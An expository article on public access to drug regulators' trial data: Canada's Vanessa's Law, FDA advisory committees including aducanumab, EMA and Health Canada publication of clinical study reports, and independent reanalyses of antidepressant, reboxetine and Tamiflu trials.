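Vanessa's Law, passed in Canada in 2014, lets the health minister release confidential business information in some cases. It is named after Vanessa Young, a 15-year-old who died in 2000 while taking the stomach drug cisapride. Under the law, business information is confidential only if it is secret and its release would threaten the company with a material financial loss or offer competitors a material gain. The minister may disclose this information without the company's consent if a product may pose a serious risk of injury. The minister may also give it to people whose work protects or promotes public health, if they need it for that purpose.

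Peter Doshi, a critic of the FDA's integrated reviews, tested that last power. He asked Health Canada, the national regulator, for trial data on three HPV vaccines and the flu drugs Tamiflu and Relenza. It offered him the data only if he signed a confidentiality agreement. He refused because he wanted other researchers to be able to check his work, and Health Canada denied his request.

In *Doshi v. Canada* (2018) the Federal Court found it unreasonable for Health Canada to refuse to give a researcher clinical trial data unless he signed a confidentiality agreement. Justice Grammond held that Parliament had passed Vanessa's Law partly to make clinical trials more transparent, and that Health Canada defeated that purpose by demanding confidentiality from every researcher as a matter of policy. He ordered the department to release the data.

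Companies' worry about poor reanalyses is most serious for vaccines. A study report lists so many possible side effects that a careless or hostile analyst will find some that, by chance, look more common in vaccinated people. If newspapers report the result, parents may refuse a vaccine that prevents cancer, and a later correction may not change their minds.

But secrecy is a poor defence against this. The best-known vaccine scare, over measles, mumps and rubella, began in 1998 with a paper on 12 children that did not use a regulator's file. A confidentiality agreement like the one Doshi rejected makes the problem worse, because it lets one researcher announce a finding while others cannot see the data. Asking researchers to publish their analysis plan before they receive the data would deal with chance findings more directly.

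Under Vanessa's Law, the minister still decides whether to disclose information, and a journalist or patient might not qualify as someone who protects public health. In 2019 Canada went further and changed its regulations so that most clinical information in a drug file stops being confidential once Health Canada has made its decision.

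## Advisory committee papers released before a decision

Canada's rule, like most disclosure of drug files, takes effect only after the regulator has decided. In the United States, some evidence can come out earlier because the FDA may consult a panel of outside experts, called an advisory committee, about a pending application. The regulation that otherwise keeps these applications confidential lets the agency release selected safety and effectiveness data for the committee's meeting. Outsiders can then read the company's and FDA staff's interpretations of the trials before the agency decides.

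### How a meeting works

The FDA decides whether to call an advisory committee meeting. If nobody has marketed a drug's active ingredient before, the agency must either send the drug to a committee before approving it or explain in writing why it did not, according to Public Citizen.

Most committee members are physicians, scientists and statisticians from outside the agency. Others represent patients or consumers, and an industry representative takes part without a vote. The FDA also adds temporary members who know the disease in question. In *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked at 88 drug meetings and found that temporary members made up half of the voters.

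The company and the FDA's reviewers normally each write a briefing document. The company argues for approval, while the reviewers present their own analyses and the problems they want the committee to discuss. A company can ask the FDA to remove confidential passages from its document, but the agency encourages companies to write documents that the FDA can publish in full. The committee has to discuss the trial results in public, so there is little point in redacting them.

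The FDA aims to post the papers at least two business days before the meeting. According to the FDA's *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC) Meeting* (2026), the agency posted its material on camizestrant, a breast cancer drug from AstraZeneca, on 28 April for a meeting on 30 April. Two days is little time to read what may be hundreds of pages. The agency starts taking written comments when it announces a meeting, often weeks earlier, so people who comment promptly have not seen the papers.

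At the meeting, the company and the FDA's staff each present their case, and the members question both. Patients, relatives and anyone else who has registered can speak during a public hearing, which usually lasts about an hour. The members then discuss the drug and vote on the FDA's questions, but the agency does not have to follow the vote.

### Aducanumab

The best-known recent meeting, on 6 November 2020, concerned aducanumab, Biogen's antibody against Alzheimer's disease. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Biogen had tested it in two trials of the same design, 301 and 302, which Biogen says included 3,285 patients at 348 sites. Each trial compared a low dose, a high dose and a placebo over 18 months.

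In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials early because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. The company then analysed another three months of data. In trial 302, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less on an 18-point scale than patients on placebo. It was unclear how much this difference would help patients recognise relatives or live independently (Associated Press, *FDA panel reviews 1st new Alzheimer's drug in 2 decades*, 2020). In trial 301 the high dose did no better than placebo.

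Biogen's main explanation for the trials' different results was the dose. During the trials it had changed the rules so that more patients could reach the full dose, and trial 301 had enrolled more of its patients before the change. According to *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease*, 29 percent of patients reached full dosing in trial 302 and 22 percent in trial 301. Biogen and the FDA's clinical reviewers also suspected that a few patients who declined unusually fast had distorted trial 301's results. Either explanation could be right, but the analysts looked for them after seeing the results. They could have searched just as hard for evidence that trial 302 had succeeded by luck.

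For this meeting the FDA and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document, which Biogen called the first in the agency's neurology division. The agency took the favourable view that trial 301 did not undermine trial 302. Pink Sheet's *Biogen’s Aducanumab* reported that the FDA's statistical reviewers disagreed in the same papers and called for a new trial. One of them, Tristan Massie, concluded that "there is no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing".

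*Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020) describes a committee annoyed by both the papers and the questions. Some members found it hard to tell the FDA's views from Biogen's in the joint document. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the committee, called the proceedings "terrifically one-sided" and complained that Massie had not given his own presentation. In its *Draft Questions* (2020), the FDA asked members to judge Study 302 "independently and without regard for Study 301". Michael Gold, the industry representative, objected that nobody could separate two trials with identical designs.

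| What the FDA asked the committee | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is trial 302, taken alone, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial support this? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Is it reasonable to treat trial 302 as the main evidence, given everything else? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

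The FDA approved aducanumab anyway on 7 June 2021, but on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market based on its effect on a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. For aducanumab, the substitute measure was the reduction in amyloid. Billy Dunn, who directed the FDA's neuroscience office, explained the decision to the committee's chair in a memo, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (2021), and acknowledged that the meeting had not directly discussed accelerated approval.

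The committee came closest to addressing the basis for approval in its third vote, on whether the drug changes the biology of the disease. Five members voted yes and six voted uncertain. The approval also depended on whether removing amyloid is likely to slow patients' decline, but the FDA never asked the committee to vote on that. Three members resigned in protest, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*, and investigators later examined the agency's dealings with Biogen.

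The papers were still very useful to outsiders. Biogen could not present trial 302 as the only evidence, because the same document included the results of the failed trial. Seven months before the agency released its full reviews, readers could also compare Biogen's interpretation with that of a statistician who had the data. Like the FDA's published reviews, the papers left out the patient records needed to repeat the calculations. Only a new trial could settle the conflict between the first two. Biogen had begun one, but ended it when it gave up the drug in 2024.

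### How often the FDA follows the vote

The FDA seldom overrules a committee as openly as it did with aducanumab. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the agency's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022, the FDA's actions had matched 262 of the 298 votes they could compare, or 88 percent. Earlier studies they cite found higher rates of disagreement, 28 percent for new drugs from 1997 to 2006 and 22 percent for votes from 2008 to 2015.

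When the FDA and a committee disagreed about a new drug, the agency was usually more lenient. It eventually approved 20 of the 60 drugs that committees had voted against and all but 5 of the 147 they had supported. A commentator quoted in RAPS's *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations* concluded that the agency "appears to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs".

The timing makes that less clear. Drugs approved after a negative vote typically waited 700 days, long enough for a company to bring new evidence. One year after the votes, the FDA had approved 8 of the 66 drugs the committee opposed (12 percent) and had not approved 22 of the 149 it favoured, a similar rate (15 percent). A fairer complaint is that the FDA rarely called the committee back to review the new evidence.

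The high rate of agreement doesn't prove that committees change the FDA's decisions either. As Daval and colleagues note, members may predict what the agency was already going to do, or the agency may set up a meeting to favour the answer it wants. If the FDA tried to do that with its questions about aducanumab, it didn't get the answer it wanted.

### Fewer meetings, then none

Most new drugs no longer go before a committee. The committees Daval and colleagues studied met 50 times in 2012 and only 18 times in each of 2020 and 2021. The FDA had sent 59 percent of the new drugs it approved in 2011 to a committee first, compared with 6 percent of those it approved in 2021 (Craven, 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*). The pandemic may have contributed, but the FDA could hold meetings online, and the number of meetings was already falling.

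In April 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, limited the role of drug company employees on the committees to reduce conflicts of interest. That September George Tidmarsh, who ran the agency's drug centre, said he was considering ending meetings about individual drugs. He thought they were redundant and required "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA", according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. He appeared to back away from this in a later interview, but the FDA held no meeting on a drug application between July 2025 and the end of April 2026.

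Jefferies, an investment bank, counted seven meetings in 2025 and found that the FDA went against the advisory vote in three cases, or 43 percent, compared with 16 percent from 2020 to 2024. Seven meetings are too few to establish a trend, and the three decisions were mixed, with two approvals after negative votes and one rejection after a positive vote.

The agency tried another format in the summer of 2025, holding expert panels on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy for menopause. Critics found the panels one-sided. Diana Zuckerman, head of the nonprofit National Center for Health Research, told BioSpace that the organisers did not seem to want "any real difference of opinion".

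Critics of the pause also argued that it hid the FDA's reasoning. McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* quotes Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, who said that people who think the agency made a mistake can often turn to the committee transcript. Another consultant, Kristina Capiak, thought staff shortages and repeated leadership changes had contributed to the pause, and that Makary's limits on industry ties may have made expertise harder to find.

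Tidmarsh had a point about advisory committee votes, since the FDA usually agrees with them. The briefing papers are much harder to replace because, without a meeting, the public normally sees none of the reviewers' analysis until the agency has decided.

Meetings resumed on 30 April 2026, when the cancer committee voted 6–3 against camizestrant and 7–1 for wider use of another AstraZeneca drug. Makary resigned in May. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, publicly favoured more meetings, and several followed that summer.

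The membership of some FDA advisory committees raised doubts about their advice. The committee for cell and gene therapies had only four standing members shortly before it met in July, and the FDA could wait until two days before a meeting to name the others, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end*. Another panel reviewed peptides, a group of unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Its members included people who promote the drugs, as Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*. The panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they are safe or work, according to Fidler (2026) in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*.

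In September the FDA (2026) began a national search for new committee members and called the committees a "cornerstone" of its work. But Diamantas's resignation took effect on 4 December, and Sara Brenner is taking over, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). It is too early to know whether Brenner will call as many meetings.

### Two meetings in July 2026

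In July 2025 the FDA rejected deramiocel, a cell therapy that Capricor wanted approved for heart disease in patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. That December, Capricor announced that a further trial had succeeded. In late July 2026 the FDA published briefing papers in which its staff concluded that the trial had missed its goals. Capricor's shares fell about 70 percent between one Friday's close and the following Monday's opening, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *FDA AdCom shuns Capricor’s DMD cell therapy amid data dispute*.

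The dispute was over the statistical analysis plan. Capricor had switched its main measure from an absolute change to a percentage change, and had made key changes to the plan after the last patient's last visit. The FDA went back to the version written before the first patient's first visit, under which the result was not statistically significant. Rao (2026), in *The FDA AdComm Reboot*, calls the FDA's approach draconian for a rare disease, and notes that Capricor had sent the agency its revised plans and heard no objection. Committee members were more worried that the result seemed to depend on how the analysts treated data from a few patients. They voted 9–3 that the trial did not show that the drug worked for the heart condition, and the FDA rejected the drug again in November.

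The day after the deramiocel vote, the same committee considered RP1, a melanoma treatment from Replimune that doctors inject into tumours. Every patient in the trial had received RP1 together with nivolumab, an established cancer drug, so nobody could be certain which of the two had shrunk the tumours. Replimune reported that 33.6 percent of patients had responded. FDA staff objected to some of the company's methods, such as injecting tumours again after they had grown, and a more conservative analysis gave 15.7 percent.

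The committee nevertheless voted 10–3 in favour. According to Rao, members were influenced by the patients who spoke at the hearing, the lack of other treatments, and a randomised trial already well under way. A week later the FDA approved the drug with a response rate of 24.2 percent on the label. A doctor who reads only the label would not know that the company and the agency's reviewers had got very different results from the same patients, as the meeting papers show. In September RAPS's *Regulatory Reconnaissance* (2026) listed news reports that an FDA official had overruled the review team, which had wanted to reject the drug.

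## Publishing clinical study reports in Europe, Canada and the United States

Advisory committee papers contain two interpretations of a trial, the company's and the FDA staff's. A reader looking for an outcome that neither discussed needs the clinical study report. Regulators in the EU, Canada and the United States have all released these reports, sometimes on request and sometimes through proactive publication, which means releasing them routinely. The EMA and Health Canada now publish them proactively for many new drugs, but the FDA stopped after publishing one this way.

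### Release on request

Before 2010 the EMA repeatedly refused to hand over trial documents. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, considered the refusals maladministration. In 2010 the agency adopted Policy 0043, which lets people in the EU request any document it holds. The agency released more than 1.9 million pages in the first few years, according to *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level*.

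Peter Doshi, who later took Health Canada to court, and Tom Jefferson made 12 requests to the EMA for documents on 29 compounds between 2011 and 2015. In *Open data 5 years on* (2016), they found that the EMA released documents quickly in 2011 but more slowly later. The median request took 301 days.

To manage demand, the EMA limited each person to five pending requests, each for no more than two documents. In December 2023 the Ombudsman ruled that this was also maladministration and asked the agency to report on its progress in phasing out its first-come, first-served queue. In reply, the European Medicines Agency (2024) described extra staff and new proactive publications meant to shorten the queue, but the queue was still long at the end of 2025. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026), 86 percent of that year's responses met the legal time limit,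 but this excludes time in the queue because the agency starts the clock only when it tells the requester that work has begun.

### Policy 0070

According to *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level*, the EMA's director, Guido Rasi, told a workshop in 2012 that the agency would publish trial data and only had to decide how. The agency adopted Policy 0070, on proactive publication, in October 2014 and put the first reports online in October 2016. The policy covers the company's overview and summaries of its trials, the study reports, and three appendices to each report: the protocol, a blank copy of the form used to record patient data, and the statistical methods.

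According to Bristows' *The EMA's clinical data publication policy*, the EMA published documents from 54 procedures in the first year, 19 of which contained commercial redactions. A procedure is one application, for a new drug or for a change such as a new use. Bruckner's *Where are the Clinical Study Reports we were promised?* describes a study of 148 of the EMA's document packages, which covered 1,005 trials. The EMA had aimed to release study reports within 60 to 150 days, but it met this target for fewer than 2 percent of them and usually took more than a year.

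In December 2018 the EMA suspended the policy because Brexit was forcing it to move from London to Amsterdam. The pandemic prolonged the suspension, and for several years the agency proactively published trial data only on covid treatments and vaccines. In September 2023 it restarted the policy for drugs containing new active substances. Since May 2025 the policy has also covered major new uses of existing drugs and most other new applications, including those that companies withdraw or the EMA's committee advises against. It still excludes generics and biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines. Castle, Blaney and Dirkzwager (2024) explain in *EMA Clinical Data Publication Policy to Cover All New Marketing Authorization Applications* that these usually come with little trial data, and that few people had looked at their files when the EMA did publish them.

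The European Medicines Agency published documents from 41 procedures in 2023, 73 in 2024 and 92 in 2025, short of the 120 it had forecast for 2025. Even so, it proactively published 2.44 million pages that year, compared with about 208,000 released on request, according to the annexes to its annual report. Nearly all the proactively published pages came from the part of the file that holds the study reports.

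### The missing years

Most of the trial data that the EMA received during the suspension is still unpublished. The European Ombudsman's *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative on how the European Medicines Agency* (2023) put the backlog at more than 1,600 procedures. The EMA had told the Ombudsman that clearing it would depend on the companies, many of which had stopped assigning staff to prepare documents for publication.

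A year later the backlog had passed 1,800 procedures, according to *Legacy procedures*, a presentation by Fernández López (2024), one of the EMA's publication specialists. The agency decided to publish a package only when somebody requests it. It had also considered working through the backlog by date or by priority, but it judged that either would take too many staff and that no list of priorities would satisfy everyone.

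The EMA has a reasonable case. At its 2025 pace, the agency would need almost 20 years to get through 1,800 procedures, and a request shows that someone wants to read the documents. But requesters have to follow the same access rules as everyone else, and the agency already has hundreds of requests it hasn't started. The arrangement also suits people who already suspect a problem with a particular drug, while a researcher who wants to compare every drug of a certain type can't browse unpublished documents. Those documents cover many drugs that doctors have only recently begun to prescribe.

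### Canada

Health Canada started later than the EMA but has been faster. Its legal basis is Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations (Public Release of Clinical Information)* (2019), which changed Canada's confidentiality rules. The change also covers applications that companies withdraw after Health Canada has found them deficient. Health Canada's guidance for companies, *Public Release of Clinical Information* (2019), lists the same kinds of documents as the EMA's policy. It also covers the riskier classes of medical devices, and people can request files from decisions made before 2019.

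Readers can use the Canadian website without an account, and people outside Canada can also request documents. When Health Canada releases documents on request, it also posts them on the site, so others don't have to request them again. By late 2020 it had published data on 75 drugs and 15 devices, according to *Transparency too little, too late?*. For the products it published proactively up to April 2021, the median time from decision to publication was 150 days, compared with 511 at the EMA.

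Health Canada planned to begin publishing new device files proactively in 2021, but it was still extending the programme to devices in late 2025. Emergo by UL, a consultancy for device manufacturers, reports 166 posted records as of 14 November 2025, though that total may include only devices.

Researchers asked all three regulators for their files on Sovaldi and Harvoni, two hepatitis C drugs made by Gilead. TranspariMED, which campaigns for openness in clinical trials, summarises the results in *Comparing regulatory transparency in Europe, the United States and Canada*. The FDA and Health Canada released many more kinds of documents than the EMA, and Health Canada was by far the fastest.

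| Regulator | Year of request | Days until the final release | Average length of 16 study reports that all three released |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 2014 | 918 | 473 pages |
| EMA | 2016 | 968 | 179 pages |
| Health Canada | 2020 | 155 for Harvoni, 351 for Sovaldi | 464 pages |

The researchers compared the reports' length, not their content, so the European versions may have been missing only appendices. The FDA's documents also took far more effort to obtain, because the researchers had to file several appeals and go to court.

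### How a report becomes public

Once Health Canada has approved a drug, it emails the company a list of the documents it intends to publish. The company has 60 days to return the documents with every proposed redaction highlighted but still readable, along with a spreadsheet that justifies each one.

Companies can ask Health Canada to remove two kinds of commercial information. One is clinical information that they didn't use to support the application, such as a secondary result that may lead to a new use for the drug. The other is a description of a test or method that only the company uses. Health Canada rejects a request if the company doesn't show that the passage fits one of these categories, or if the information is already public. The company then gets one more chance to justify the redaction before Health Canada decides. The EMA has a similar process. It doesn't let companies black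 out whole paragraphs or pages, according to Certara (2025), a firm that prepares these documents for drug companies. A company that still objects can go to court, as PTC did over Translarna.

The company also has to anonymise the documents. It removes or recodes details that identify a patient directly, such as a name or a trial number. Details like age, sex and country are harder to handle, because each is harmless alone but several together may identify one person. Health Canada recommends keeping the chance of identifying anyone to about 9 percent, or one in eleven, which means each patient should share the same combination of details with at least ten others.

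If only three patients match, the company can replace the exact age with a range, say 45 to 54, and count again. It can also shift all the dates by the same number of days, which hides when a patient fell ill but preserves the time since the first dose. Health Canada prefers such changes to redacting the data because researchers can still use the altered data.

The result depends heavily on whether the company looks for the other ten patients in the same trial, in similar trials, or among everyone in a region. With a larger group, it needs to alter less but has to estimate how many people match. Companies can avoid most of this calculation by giving a rough rating of the risk, as they did for 40 of the 92 procedures the EMA published in 2025. Health Canada accepts such ratings but considers them less precise and more likely to leave readers without useful detail.

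After the final check, the company turns the accepted redactions into solid boxes, so that nobody can read or search the text underneath. Health Canada adds a watermark and aims to publish within 120 days of the first email. Its terms of use forbid readers to sell the information or use it to get a drug approved anywhere. The EMA also has terms of use and requires readers to log in to see the documents.

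According to Quigley's *Clinical data publication* (2024), the EMA invites the company to prepare its documents while the drug is still under review, expects them within 30 days of its committee's opinion, and aims to publish them within 120 days of the opinion. The EMA and Health Canada each accept documents that the other has already checked. They can also share the work from the start if at least 70 percent of the documents are the same and their decisions fall within six months of each other, according to Certara.

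Redactions can be light. For the cancer drug Darzalex, the EMA and Health Canada released almost the same documents and removed mostly investigators' names and patients' trial numbers. In the hepatitis C files, however, Health Canada blacked out all the accounts of individual deaths and serious side effects to protect patients' privacy. Doctors need such accounts to judge whether the drug may have caused a death, which they can't do from a table of how many patients died.

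### The FDA's single report

In January 2018 the FDA announced a pilot programme to publish study reports from the main trials of nine newly approved drugs. Participation was voluntary for companies. The agency published one report, on Janssen's prostate cancer drug Erleada, only 33 days after approving the drug. It published no others and ended the pilot in March 2020.

No other programme has replaced it. The FDA cites the logistical difficulty of running such a programme and encourages companies to publish the reports themselves, according to *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing*. It has also called aligning publication with foreign regulators a long-term goal. More recently, its efforts at openness have focused on rejection letters, which are a few pages long and much easier to redact than clinical study reports.

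American readers can often find what they need on the Canadian or European website, since companies tend to submit the same trials to all three regulators. If a drug's maker has applied only in the United States, or hasn't yet had a decision elsewhere, readers have to request the file under the Freedom of Information Act and wait for FDA staff to go through it.

### Pfizer's vaccine file

The best-known request of this kind was for the file on Comirnaty, the covid vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. The FDA approved the vaccine in August 2021, and within days a group called Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency asked for the data behind the decision. The group sued the FDA in a Texas federal court that September.

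The FDA counted at least 329,000 pages and proposed to release 500 a month, which would have taken about 55 years. It said that its staff had to check each page line by line for trade secrets and personal details, and that the responsible office had ten employees and about 400 other requests to handle. The group pointed out that the agency had reviewed the application in 108 days, and wanted the whole file in about the same time.

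On 6 January 2022 Judge Mark Pittman ordered the FDA to release 12,000 pages by the end of the month and 55,000 pages every month after that. The monthly rate was 110 times what the agency had proposed, and at that pace releasing 329,000 pages would take about six months. Pittman later let the agency begin with smaller batches, and in December 2024 he also ordered it to produce the file on the vaccine's earlier emergency authorisation.

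The FDA's offer of about 500 pages a month was plausible for ten people with hundreds of other requests to answer, although it made the agency look as if it wanted to hide the file. A careful reader may need several minutes for a page of patient data, and federal employees can be prosecuted for releasing trade secrets. The weakness is in the procedure, because the FDA starts redacting only after somebody requests a file and has to do the work itself. In 2025 the EMA published about 200,000 pages a month, largely because companies prepare the redacted versions and the agency checks them.

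Under that system, companies choose what to propose for removal and have an interest in removing too much, so the regulator needs enough staff to challenge them. The FDA would probably also need new legal powers to make companies do the work, because its pilot had to rely on companies that volunteered.

### What remains closed

None of the three regulators gives outsiders usable individual participant data. The FDA released some in response to the hepatitis C request, but TranspariMED says it redacts such data so heavily that they are useless. The EMA, which holds few of these data, promised in 2014 to publish them in a second phase of Policy 0070. Certara reports that the EMA initially included them in the 2025 expansion, then left them out.

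Health Canada excludes patient records from publication, and without them outsiders can't recompute a trial's results. The agency argues that anonymising the records with current methods would take a great deal of work and destroy much of their research value. This is a serious objection to putting them on a public website, but a much weaker one to letting researchers analyse them under an agreement in a secure system, as some companies already do.

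The agencies also exclude most manufacturing details and animal studies from these programmes, although the European Medicines Agency has made an exception for covid vaccines. In 2025 it published 209 documents on Comirnaty and Moderna's Spikevax, including measurements of leftover DNA, according to its *Key figures in 2025*.

### Who reads the reports

Drug companies and consultants received 56 percent of the pages that the EMA released on request in 2025, while academics received 10 percent. Anyone can download the documents that the agency publishes proactively. Its website recorded 23,996 views and 57,428 downloads in 2022, when almost all the new material concerned covid, according to a presentation by the European Medicines Agency (2023). These figures don't show how many people read past the summary.

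Few medical researchers use regulators' files. In one survey of researchers who write Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence from many trials to guide doctors, only 3 percent had obtained data from a regulator. The length of clinical study reports probably puts many of them off, since a review may cover dozens of trials.

*European Medicines Agency Policy 0070* describes correspondence in 2017 with academics who had published analyses of clinical study reports. All those who replied said they could not have done the work without the reports, and none raised specific concerns about redaction. But they had obtained their reports before Policy 0070 took effect, so most had little experience of reports anonymised under it. One team had used redacted reports from a company's website, and its author did not recall the redactions affecting the analysis.

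## What independent reanalyses of trial data found

Academics rarely ask regulators for trial documents, but a few teams that obtained them have changed what doctors believe about widely used drugs. In most of these cases a journal article was misleading, and the regulator's staff had assessed the same trials more accurately.

### Antidepressant trials missing from the journals

Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, led the best-known comparison of the agency's reviews with journal articles. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used FDA reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, covering 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. Colleagues had obtained paper copies of the reviews for the eight older drugs under the Freedom of Information Act,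 and the rest were on the FDA's website. Companies must register with the FDA every trial they plan to use in an application and name its main outcome in advance, so the team could check whether each trial was published and whether the article reported that outcome.

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive anyway | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
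| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The published articles presented 48 of 51 trials as successes (94 percent), while the FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51 percent). Journals presented 11 trials as positive although the FDA disagreed. In these trials, the planned main outcome had not reached statistical significance, and the article highlighted another result as if it were the main one. Nine of these articles left out the planned outcome.

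The team also compared effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between the average results on drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely patients' scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Many documents did not give the standard deviation, so the team worked backwards from the P value. They converted it into a t statistic, which grows as the result becomes harder to explain by chance, and used the formula

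g = t × √(1/n_drug + 1/n_placebo)

where g is the effect size and n is the number of patients in each group. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an exaggeration of 32 percent. For individual drugs it ranged from 11 to 69 percent.

The same formula shows why half the trials could fail even though the drugs work. A typical trial had about 150 patients. With 75 in each group, a result is statistically significant only if the measured effect size is at least about 0.32, so a drug with a true effect of 0.31 would fail about half the time, even in honest trials. When Turner's team combined the trials of each drug, all 12 drugs beat placebo. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment*, a later analysis of 522 trials that included unpublished results, found that all 21 drugs beat placebo, mostly by modest amounts. The journals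 had misled doctors about how well antidepressants work, which matters when a doctor weighs a drug's benefits against its side effects or compares it with psychotherapy.

Turner's team could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them. The team also ignored articles that covered several trials, so some results it counted as unpublished had probably appeared in some form.

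The FDA had no reason to reconsider its approvals, because its reviewers already knew about the failed trials. It generally wants two convincing trials and accepts that others may fail. Vilazodone, for example, succeeded in two trials and failed in five, but journals published only the two successes.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, a 2022 update by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, covers 30 trials of vilazodone and three other newer drugs, with 13,747 patients. The FDA considered 15 of the trials positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Journals accurately reported seven of the other 15 (47 percent), compared with 11 percent in a slightly revised count of the older trials. Six were never published. The last two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a single combined article with a favourable result, which did not use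 the planned method for handling patients who dropped out. Using results from the planned method, Turner and colleagues calculated a combined effect of 0.10, which was not significant.

The average effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data. This exaggeration of 0.05 was half as large as before and came entirely from vilazodone and desvenlafaxine. It disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Trial registration and the 2007 law requiring companies to post results probably helped, but the researchers note that the American government had barely enforced that law, leaving more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

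### Reboxetine

Regulators did less well with reboxetine, an antidepressant that many European countries approved from 1997 but the United States turned down. IQWiG, a German institute that assesses the benefits and harms of medicines, asked the manufacturer, Pfizer, for a list of every trial, but Pfizer did not provide a complete one. The institute identified at least 16 trials with about 4,600 patients but lacked data on almost two-thirds of those patients, and it said in its preliminary report that it could not make a meaningful assessment. Pfizer then handed over most of the missing data.

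In *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (2010), Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues analysed 13 trials of short-term treatment. Data on 74 percent of the 4,098 patients had never been published. Only one of the seven placebo-controlled trials they combined had been published as a full article. In that trial, 48 percent of patients on reboxetine recovered, compared with 27 percent on placebo. In the other six, the figures were 42 and 41 percent. Across the eight trials with data on side effects, 12 percent of patients on reboxetine dropped out because of side effects, twice the rate on placebo. The two published trials had shown no difference in this rate.

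"Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression" concluded that the drug was "ineffective and potentially harmful", and calculated that published data exaggerated its benefit by up to 115 percent. That figure compares odds ratios, which are 1 when two treatments do equally well. The odds ratio for recovery was 2.51 in the published trial and 1.17 in all seven trials combined, so the first is 115 percent larger.

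European regulators did their own review and disagreed. MHRA's *Reboxetine* (2011), a report by the British medicines regulator, objects that the Germans had used only seven of 11 placebo-controlled trials. With all 11, 51 percent of patients responded to reboxetine and 44 percent to placebo, a statistically significant difference. The four extra trials were early, small and run mainly in hospitals. Two had lasted only four weeks, too short for the German criteria, and Eyding's team had excluded a third because its result was so much better than the rest.

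The two sides' results were closer than their conclusions suggest. The MHRA calls the results "fairly similar" and says both point to a small benefit. It also questions combining all the patients in one analysis. Two large trials had included people with milder depression, and among those with mild or moderate symptoms, 45 percent responded to reboxetine and 56 percent to placebo. Among severely depressed patients, the response rate was about eight percentage points higher on reboxetine than on placebo.

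This seems a good reason to restrict reboxetine to severe depression, but the regulators left its approval unchanged. The MHRA's report in one place describes the drug as effective for "moderate or severe" depression, but elsewhere says that studies have not shown a benefit in mild or moderate cases. The regulators found no previously unknown side effects, but that doesn't address the German finding that twice as many patients dropped out because of side effects. Germany's public insurers nevertheless stopped paying for reboxetine in 2011.

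The published articles were wrong about reboxetine, and so was a British treatment guideline that relied on them and called the drug as effective as other antidepressants. A Pfizer spokesperson told PharmaTimes that the company discloses its trial results to regulators around the world (*IQWiG analysis slams Pfizer’s antidepressant reboxetine*). That didn't help doctors, who could not read the regulators' full assessments. Eyding and colleagues point out that outsiders therefore couldn't tell how European regulators had dealt with the later, weaker trials, or why American regulators had reached a different decision.

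### Tamiflu and the missing pneumonia tests

Governments stockpiled the flu drug oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, partly because they expected it to prevent pneumonia and other complications. A 2003 article had combined ten company trials, most of which had never been published in full, and reported that the drug more than halved hospital admissions among people with confirmed flu.

A Cochrane team decided to stop relying on journal articles and spent four years trying to obtain the full study reports. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) covers 46 trials of Tamiflu and its competitor Relenza and is based on more than 160,000 pages of these reports.

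*Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014) separately covers the 20 trials that tested Tamiflu. Adults on the drug began to feel better 16.8 hours sooner than adults on placebo. Otherwise healthy children improved 29 hours sooner, but children with asthma did not benefit. Tamiflu made no difference to how many adults went to hospital. It caused one extra case of vomiting for every 22 adults treated. When people took it to avoid catching flu, it cut the number who developed symptoms by 55 percent, but about one more person in 100 had a psychiatric problem.

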